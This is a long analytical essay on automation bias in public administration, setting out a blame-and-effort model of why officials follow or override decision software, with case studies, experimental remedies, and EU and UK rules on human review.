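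The West Point data do not confirm this explanation. After controlling for group, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. But the model was designed to detect a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a bias that first grows with knowledge and then shrinks. Cadets were also more doubtful than civilians that AI is more accurate than people, but attitudes to AI did not predict errors in the model either. To find out whether training protects cadets, the academy could randomly choose half of a class to take the AI course first, then test everyone before the other half takes it.

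## Why following can be safer for an official than overriding

A clerk at a job centre may have read and understood a man's file, be fairly sure that the software has put him in the wrong category, and still accept its answer. Her supervisor asks for reasons only when she departs from the software, and other people are waiting to be seen. She relies on the software without trusting it, and if it is wrong, she makes the same error of commission as a colleague who believed it.

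### The cost of a mistaken override

Suppose an official wants only to keep her own blame and effort low. Let q be her estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. If she overrides it and it was right after all, she receives blame B. If she follows it and it was wrong, she receives blame F. Overriding also takes effort e, whether or not she turns out to be right. Her expected costs are

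overriding: (1 − q) × B + e

following: q × F

She overrides only if following would cost her more, which means that

q > (B + e) / (B + F)

When both mistakes bring equal blame and overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 50 per cent, and she does whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. With B = 4, F = 1 and e = 0, the threshold is 80 per cent. If she thinks the advice is 75 per cent likely to be wrong, her expected blame is 0.75 for following and 1 for overriding, so she follows. If her estimates are sound and she follows the advice in 100 such cases, 75 people receive a wrong decision, compared with 25 if she had overridden it every time.

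| Situation | B | F | e | She overrides only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| More blame for a mistaken override | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| The same, plus a written justification | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% |
| The same, plus a very long justification | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| More blame for mistakenly following | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% |

In the fourth row, the official never overrides the software, even when she is certain it is wrong. In the last row, she overrides advice she thinks is 75 per cent likely to be right. Kentucky's judges may have been in that position when they gradually returned to money bail, since people notice when a released defendant commits a crime.

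The numbers are invented, and the rule leaves out an official's conscience, but it does show how working conditions affect the choice. A target for closed cases raises e, because the ten minutes spent on an override could have gone to the next file. A default raises e if changing it requires a form or a supervisor's approval, as it did for high scores at the Allegheny hotline. Requiring officials to justify overrides but not acceptances raises e and probably B, because it gives superiors a signed explanation to criticise. This requirement can still be sensible, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did harm with their overrides, and having to give reasons might have stopped some of them.

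Targets can also keep an official from finding out that the advice is wrong. Suppose the software errs in a share p of cases, and a check that costs her c always reveals the truth. Without the check she follows the advice and expects blame of p × F. With it she pays c every time, plus e whenever she has to override. Checking is therefore worth her while only if

p × (F − e) > c

If the software is wrong in one case in 20, F is 1 and e is 0.5, the official will open the file to check only if the burden of checking is less than 0.025, a fortieth of the blame for following a wrong recommendation. Otherwise she leaves it closed, and an observer can't distinguish her from someone who trusts the software blindly.

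Some experimental evidence suggests that people blame a decision-maker more for rejecting an algorithm's advice than for following it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment got no similar protection. Giving the standard treatment normally protects a doctor, so participants seem to have penalized going against the AI in itself. But they were judging a short written scenario, and an official's supervisor may judge differently.

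### Polish clerks who had little use for the tool

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and about a third of people were given the one for which job centres had little to offer. Clerks could accept a profile without giving a reason, but they had to justify changing it.

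According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode the program in just under one case in 100. The main reason was that they had too little time to think each case through (e in the formula), but they also feared trouble with their superiors if anyone later challenged a decision (B). Later research found that clerks corrected under 4 per cent of profiles.

Admiration for the program is unlikely to explain such low rates. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These answers came from offices rather than individual clerks, and a clerk can find a classification useless without thinking it wrong. Even so, this is the clearest case here of officials following software that many of them did not value.

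The override rate also misses some disagreement. The interview included a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, with 22 set answers, and a clerk who chose a different answer could get a different profile. This required no justification and was not recorded as an override, so by the formula it was a much easier way to disagree. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit the client's expectations, others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and many left the decision to the computer. Niklas also wrote the AlgorithmWatch article, so the two accounts are not independent.

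It is also unclear what would have made a profile wrong. The ministry had tuned the formula to divide the unemployed into three groups in the proportions 20–60–20, later 15–70–15, and never estimated anyone's chances of finding work. A clerk who accepted a profile may have been deferring more to a budget decision than to a prediction.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It names four kinds of influence on how clerks supervised the program: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Every office had the same software, but its output was final in only some of them, which supports the argument that the setting matters.

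### What the Home Office tool records

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration case an official should consider next and for what action. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. Nobody has published how often officials reject one, so we can't tell whether they defer more or less than the Polish clerks did.

The Home Office told the UK's information regulator, the ICO, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate (*Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system, and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant.

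The regulator accepted this explanation, but the dispute was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents under freedom of information law. It relied on the department's statements and user guides, which describe what officials are supposed to do. The Home Office also told the complainant that it checks a random sample from its data and rules each year. This check can find a faulty rule but doesn't show whether officials notice when a sound rule produces a bad recommendation.

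The campaign group Privacy International argues that harsh targets and backlogs encourage officials to rubber-stamp recommendations, because accepting one takes less work than examining and rejecting it. The Home Office's denial does not fully address this argument, because an office with no target for acceptances can still have one for completed cases, and that alone would discourage overrides.

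Privacy International also objects that officials have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. The effect of this is uncertain, because a longer window gives a manager more time to press an official to change their mind but also makes a mistaken rejection easier to correct, which should lower B.

Lawyers for affected migrants, in a statement published by Privacy International, say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. That would fit a system in which officials have to justify a decision only when they disagree with the recommendation. But a sensible official might also give no reasons when a recommendation is obviously right, and the lawyers see only cases in which something is in dispute. Chiusi (2026) still calls the tool opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group.

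### A Spanish risk level that officers can only raise

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire and a program called VioGén assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" (negligible) to "extreme". The level determines what protection the police give her. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reports that officers may raise the level but not lower it, and that they leave it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

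Eticas takes this as a sign that officers are delegating their judgment to the program, but the 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a 2014 publication, before the police adopted the version that Eticas examined, and Eticas had no access to the system's data. At one point the audit also describes it as the share of officers who left the score alone, when it is the share of cases. Officials gave the same percentage a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, but they may have been repeating the old statistic. The rule also inflates agreement, because an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it.

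If officers considered only blame, we would expect more overrides in Spain. Few people will ever know if an officer raises a level unnecessarily, but a killing after a low score may lead to an inquiry. With B = 1 and F = 4, the officer should raise the level whenever she thinks it is more than 20 per cent likely to be too low. Officers seldom do so, perhaps partly because extra protection takes up scarce police time. If that makes e equal to 2, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The score may also shield an officer from blame, which would lower F. Eticas cites research from 2020 in which officers relied on the program more as the pandemic added to their workload, but gives no figures.

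Alternatively, the officers may have had no reason to disagree. The Star reports that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. If an officer knew only those averages and treated renewed harm as proof that the level had been too low, their estimate of the chance that the level was too low would be below the 20 per cent threshold in every such case.

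The program's failures are still serious. At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk, the two lowest levels. Whether an officer made an error of commission in any of these 55 cases depends on what that officer knew and could have found out. The scores did have some predictive value. In 2021, about 87 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels and 13 per cent at the three highest, which accounted for the other 43 killings. Relative to those shares, killings were roughly five times as common at the higher levels. This comparison is crude because the killings span many years and the police gave women at the higher levels more protection.

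### Arrests after a face match

American police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's image with a database of photographs. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) reported the best-known error, the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The document that named him carried a warning that a match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. The police then showed a line-up of six photographs, including his, to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had seen only the shop's video. He had an alibi, but the police had not checked for one.

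The line-up provided little independent check on the software. It had searched for a face resembling the thief's, so an innocent man the search found was likely to resemble the thief to a person as well. The alibi would have been a better test because it didn't depend on his face.

*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), examined 23 police departments with detailed records. Fifteen had arrested people identified by facial recognition software without other evidence connecting them to the crime. Basic police work could probably have prevented most of the eight wrongful arrests the reporters knew of. Nobody knows how many matches detectives looked into and dropped, so the override rate can't be calculated.

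The blame formula may apply here, since dropping a good match can leave a crime unsolved, and the city of Detroit, not the detective, paid Williams a settlement in 2024. But nothing in his case indicates that the detective doubted the match, so trust in the software explains the arrest at least as well as fear of blame.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Its causes are disputed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence,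 Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

The explanations have different implications for automation bias. If every record available to an officer was out of date, checking the target against those records would not have exposed the mistake. If someone had warned that the building was a school and an officer preferred the system's output, that would be a clear error of commission. An officer might also have ignored a warning for reasons unrelated to the software, such as pressure to keep to a schedule.

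A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer to decide on each one, because many people may have worked in parallel and some may have reviewed targets long before the war. The number of proposed targets they rejected has not been made public.

### Feeling less responsible and taking the blame

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the engineer Mary Cummings argued that a computer can act as a "moral buffer" by creating psychological distance between a person and the consequences of an action, so that the person may feel less responsible for the harm. She drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a man electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 65 per cent of participants went on to the strongest shock, compared with 30 per cent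 when they had to press his hand onto a plate.

However, Milgram varied the distance to the victim, and no computer gave advice in his experiments. The closest evidence comes from Skitka's simulator, where students who felt they could hand over responsibility to the aid made more errors, but the correlation cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first. The Polish clerks fit the idea poorly because they feared being held responsible for an override, which is different from feeling no responsibility for the outcome.

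*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the person protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes. Green (2021) similarly argues that government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

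Case histories show that this can happen but not how often. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the police had concluded that she was streaming a television show at the time, so not all the blame was misplaced. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides experimental support. Participants blamed the driver more than the automated car when both had erred. In the medical experiment, by contrast, following the AI's advice to give standard treatment reduced the doctor's liability.

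Both ideas can apply to the same official. She may underestimate F when she decides, because of a moral buffer or a belief that the software will take the blame, and then face a large F because of a crumple zone once something has gone wrong. If she expects F to be 1 when it is really 4, with B = 4 and no effort, she waits until she is 80 per cent sure the recommendation is wrong before overriding it, although 50 per cent would have been enough to protect her.

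## What reduces errors of commission

Each remedy addresses a particular step in the error. A job-centre clerk may accept a profile she knows is wrong because overriding it means writing a justification and having trouble with her supervisor. A simpler override procedure would help her, but a warning about automation bias would not. The warning might help a colleague who accepts the same profile without opening the file.

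Studies tested these remedies mostly on students and online workers, with a few pilots, radiologists and police officers, using simulated or test cases. How well any of the remedies works for officials handling their own caseload is an open question.

### Warnings, prompts and a second person

Skitka tried several ways of making people check. In the simulator described earlier, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. The aid gave each crew six wrong instructions.

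| What the students heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make errors of omission and commission with such aids | 2.59 |

The order to check did not reliably reduce errors by itself. Students who also learned about the two kinds of error made a third fewer errors of commission than those with the usual training, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Skitka reports that they did significantly better than both other groups. However, they averaged 2.59 errors against 3.31 for students who were only ordered to check, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors if the groups were equally large. The order and the explanation together clearly reduced errors, but how much the explanation added is uncertain.

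Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, but this had no effect. The word appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, so it didn't help crews tell when to check. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams even though the document that named him carried a similar general warning.

Adding a second person did not reduce errors either. The co-pilots had sums to do, and each member of a pair may have left the checking to the other. With 48 crews in each group, the study could have missed a reduction of half an error per crew. Skitka's co-pilots also saw the same instructions as the pilots, so the study did not test whether a colleague who decides the case without seeing the software's recommendation would reduce errors.

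None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. An order to check the aid's instructions is little help when the aid gives none. Some students had also learned to keep watching the instruments when the aid was silent, but that takes constant attention, whereas checking an instruction takes one glance.

In the simulator, a check took a few seconds and could not mislead anyone, because the gauges were always right. Skitka did not report how much time the extra checks took or whether students rejected more correct instructions. In an office, adding a second person doubles the staff time for each file, while explaining the two errors takes a few minutes of training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states in its abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is true if preventing it means eliminating it,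 but an agency could reasonably want to reduce it by a third.

### Accountability for accuracy

Holding people accountable for their decisions is meant to make checking worth the effort. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But a caseworker who is accountable for the number of files she closes is rewarded for not checking.

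*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment with 52 students in a simulated combat task. They made more identification errors when the aid was right 60 per cent of the time than when it was right 80 per cent, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Accountable students may have caught more of the poor aid's mistakes, or they may have rejected more of the good aid's correct advice.

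Accountability had no significant effect on the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including one by Kupfer and colleagues in which people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with more accurate decisions. Stressing their responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked.

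These results may mean that people need to know what to look for, and that reminding them of their responsibility does not teach them this. Accountability can also backfire if supervisors review only overrides, because accepting the advice is then the safer choice. To encourage more checking, an agency would also have to review a sample of acceptances, which takes reviewers' time.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

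Trainers can show trainees software errors instead of telling them that errors happen. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which some trainees encountered false diagnoses while learning to use an aid. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, but they did not watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

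Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 23 engineering students and the simulated space capsule. All the students heard that the aid could fail, and during training about half also saw it overlook two of ten faults. In the test, the aid overlooked two more faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

The training worked well against the type of failure it had included. When the aid first overlooked a fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard a warning missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen such a failure in training. For the second overlooked fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, presumably because the students who had only heard a warning had now seen a failure.

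Seeing the aid overlook faults did not reduce errors of commission. About 74 per cent of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Students who had seen these failures had learned to look for overlooked faults, but they trusted the aid's diagnoses as before. In the later Berlin experiment, the early failure was a wrong diagnosis, and students who had seen it were less likely to accept another.

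A benefits office that wants caseworkers to catch false fraud flags should therefore train them on examples of such flags. It could take these from closed cases in which the mistake has since come to light. Training on fraudulent claims that the software failed to flag would instead teach caseworkers to look for missed fraud.

The drawback is extra checking. While no fault was showing, students who had seen the aid overlook faults opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. Bahner and colleagues did not report how often either group rejected correct diagnoses. There is some reason to worry that training could increase such rejections, since students in the soldier experiments who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids. All of these effects appeared within hours of training, whereas a caseworker might not see another false flag for months.

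### Deciding first, or waiting for the advice

A person who has already thought about a case has something to compare the advice with. Designers can prompt this thinking by asking for a decision first, delaying the advice, or hiding it until the person asks for it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, compared all three methods with the usual display, which shows advice and an explanation immediately.

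199 American online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace. The figures for meals where the AI was right are approximate because they are calculated from the other rows.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Decide first, wait or ask |
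|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The three measures cut errors of commission by a quarter and did not differ significantly from one another. People with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

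Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on wrong advice must have come with a loss on right advice. People made the right choice about 19 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong and about 5 points less often when it was right. If p is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, the measures improve accuracy only if

p × 19 > (1 − p) × 5

which means that the aid must be wrong in more than about 21 per cent of cases. With an aid that is wrong in one case in 20, the same changes would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The loss of 5 points is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but even a loss of 2 points would outweigh the gain with an aid that accurate. An office might still accept the trade if following a wrong recommendation did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

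The delay lasted only 30 seconds, which would add up to about 40 minutes a day across the whole Allegheny hotline. But participants found these versions of the system more complex, and those who most liked and trusted the system they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose a design by asking its staff which they preferred could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Among participants who said they did, the three measures raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent on meals where the advice was wrong. Among the others, the increase from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant.

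Later studies have mostly examined whether people decide before or after seeing the advice. According to Romeo and Conti, Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In medical diagnosis, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that seeing the AI's answer first made readers more accurate but also more easily misled by its mistakes. Some of those who decided first stuck to their own answer when the AI disagreed, which can lead people to reject correct advice. Others trusted the AI too much after it had confirmed their judgment.

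These findings seem to conflict with the experiments on criminal risk, in which people who estimated first ended up at least as close to the program's score as those who did not. Those participants had little reason to stick to their own estimates, which were barely informative. In the meal experiment, participants could have chosen the right ingredient without help in about half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Deciding first probably helps most when the official has information that the software lacks, as when a screener has just spoken to the caller.

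Time to think also matters. Romeo and Conti report that in a study by Cao and colleagues (2023), people who had longer to look at a problem before the advice appeared relied more on their own judgment, while those who had to hurry after seeing the advice stayed closer to the AI's answer. Asking officials for a first decision will probably not help much if they have no time to make one.

### Showing how sure the software is

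Displaying the software's confidence is meant to direct attention to the cases where a check is most likely to find an error. Suppose software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 claims and marks 100 claims as uncertain, including 40 of the 50 it gets wrong. A caseworker who checks only the marked claims can find four-fifths of the mistakes by checking a tenth of the claims. But the other ten mistakes are among the 900 claims that the software presents as safe, which she now has even less reason to check. The fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier found that people put in less effort when an AI is confident.

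Showing officials the software's confidence helps only if the software reports low confidence when its recommendations are wrong. In a meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues included a version that stated the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Confidence figures take almost no time to read. They could also stop officials from second-guessing and rejecting correct advice on claims that the software handles well, but the experiment gave no sign of that either.

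### When explanations help and when they mislead

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. In the earlier formula for checking, p × (F − e) > c, an explanation helps by lowering c, the effort of checking. It should make no difference if the check was already easy or if the explanation is as hard to follow as the case itself.

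In one experiment, 340 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

Without the highlighting, people followed wrong advice more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighting reduced this error only in the hardest mazes, where it also made people more accurate overall, so it cannot have led them to reject much correct advice. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too. The theory fits the easy and hard mazes but does not predict how difficult a task must be before an explanation helps.

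The highlighted route was an unusually good explanation because it always exposed the error. A fraud flag could do something similar by showing the tax record behind it, including the name and date of birth, so that a caseworker could see if the income belonged to someone else. Many explanations only list the factors that most affected the score, such as "three earlier reports and a missed appointment", which sounds just as convincing when the score is wrong.

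An explanation of that kind can increase reliance on wrong advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced an AI's reading of a mammogram. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between the groups were not significant. In other studies that Romeo and Conti review, complicated explanations added to people's mental load, and very simple ones left them most vulnerable to wrong advice. Neither kind makes a mistake easier to find, so the length of an explanation apparently does not matter.

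Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, found that explanations did not reduce the bias in a game and a simulated radiology task, and sometimes increased it. The explanations also saved time and often improved accuracy. Both can be true if the AI was usually right, because people who accept its advice faster then gain more from the good advice than they lose from the bad. An agency that measured only speed and average accuracy would consider such explanations a success and miss the additional errors of commission.

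The research is hard to sum up because similar explanations have had different effects. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, model cards, which describe a system's training data, known biases and intended use, reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. The survey attributes such contradictions partly to too little testing with intended users. The study of Dutch police officers did test intended users, and a one-sentence explanation made no significant difference to their trust.

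A new kind of explanation warns people about an AI's unfairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special training to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how strongly the AI favoured Black or white prisoners. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

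The chart hardly changed how often people agreed with the AI (58.9 per cent without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it). Because the advice was right half the time, the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice can be calculated from this figure and their overall accuracy. They followed about 49 per cent of the wrong recommendations without the chart and 47 per cent with it, and about 68 and 66 per cent of the right ones. If the chart had any effect on agreement, it made people slightly less likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong. Their rating of the system's usability fell from 73 to 65 out of 100 with the chart.

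Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made decisions fairer, because the gap between a person's accuracy for Black and for white prisoners was smallest when the chart was on the screen. But each person made only eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Over a few decisions, even someone with no racial bias will usually be right more often for one group than for the other by luck. The last column of the table shows the average gap to expect from a person who is right 60 per cent of the time whatever the prisoner's race.

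| | Decisions per person | Measured gap (percentage points) | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11 | 14 |

Before the experiment, the researchers concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. But chance alone would produce a decline of 13 points, most of the decline they measured, and in every condition the gap was no larger than chance would produce. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

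## Whether legal duties of human review catch wrong recommendations

An agency can choose whether to train its staff on false flags or show them how certain each recommendation is, but it often has less choice about involving a person, because European data protection and AI laws treat human review as a safeguard. Software applies the same rules to everyone, so its decisions are consistent but can overlook what is unusual about one family. A human reviewer should notice this, correct mistakes and listen to the person affected. However, requiring review by law does not guarantee that reviewers will catch wrong recommendations in practice.

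### What data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

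Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a benefits office's software stops payments by itself, the article applies, but if a clerk only has to click "accept" first, the office can argue that it does not. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the GDPR leaves the required level of human involvement unclear, and that an outsider can hardly prove whether a person really made the decision.

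In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to a human. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the lender decided. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the ruling to mean that this can apply even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise.

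Officials' deference therefore matters legally, but the court set no threshold for it. An agreement rate would be a poor threshold, because it includes decisions the official would have made without the score. The ruling also applies to accurate and inaccurate scores alike, so it does not help anyone find the inaccurate ones.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Clicking "accept" without opening the file would probably not count as meaningful involvement, but a clerk who reads the file carefully and still misses evidence that the recommendation is wrong would probably meet the standard, because the test concerns her part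 in the decision and not whether she got it right.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that agencies use in education, public services, asylum and criminal proceedings. It divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
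|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and enable them to stay aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 4 | Both | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level | Already applies |

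The two oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include most of the public decisions discussed here, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also weakened Article 4 of the Act, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI.

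Article 14 is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. A page in the manual might satisfy a literal reading of this duty. If a caseworker read that page and still followed a false flag, the mistake would not show that the provider had broken the law. Skitka's simulator experiment showed that this kind of awareness is a weak protection.

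Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading, in which providers must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. A provider would still not have to guarantee that every overseer resists the bias, and it could not do so, because the deployer controls workload, staffing and training. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must also make their staff aware of it.

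The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, so a provider worried about fines might design its system in a way that leads overseers to reject too many recommendations. Such over-rejection does the most harm when the software is accurate.

Article 14 may not cover some systems, because a provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example if it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a system. The gap is smaller for risk scores, because under the 2024 text, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

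### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people's ability to judge an algorithm's output case by case, and Green concludes from the research that people cannot do this reliably.

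The second step of the argument is that an agency can more easily adopt a tool that makes many mistakes, or that many people think unjust, once it can promise that a person will make the final decision. If that person cannot provide the promised protection, the rule has made the tool easier to adopt without making it safer. The official may then take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

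Green would let government agencies use software in decisions, but not let it decide alone. An agency would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. It would then have to publish the justification and get approval through a democratic review before using the tool.

By this standard, the child-protection tool in *Better Together?* has a stronger case than Dane County's pretrial tool, which made no significant difference to the judge's error rate in the interim results. But researchers learned this only by trying the tools on real cases. A rule that requires evidence before approval would therefore have to allow limited trials first, or agencies could never collect that evidence.

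One reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee software varies a lot between workplaces. Allegheny's screeners, for example, had their own information to compare with a falsely low score. This is a good objection to the claim that oversight never works, but not to asking each agency for evidence.

Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. The German research institute HIIG argues, based on a case study of lending, that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer may have to decide what is fair as well as what is likely, and accuracy rates do not measure how well she judges fairness. However, an officer who simply accepts the score does not exercise this judgment.

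The reply I find hardest to dismiss concerns appeals.

Green's definition of oversight covers only judgment at the moment an algorithm produces its output, so it excludes later appeals. A woman who appeals the end of her payments can bring a letter from her employer, which gives the official information that the software lacked. But appeals do not help people who never file one, perhaps because they do not know that software was involved.

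### Proving that a reviewer deferred

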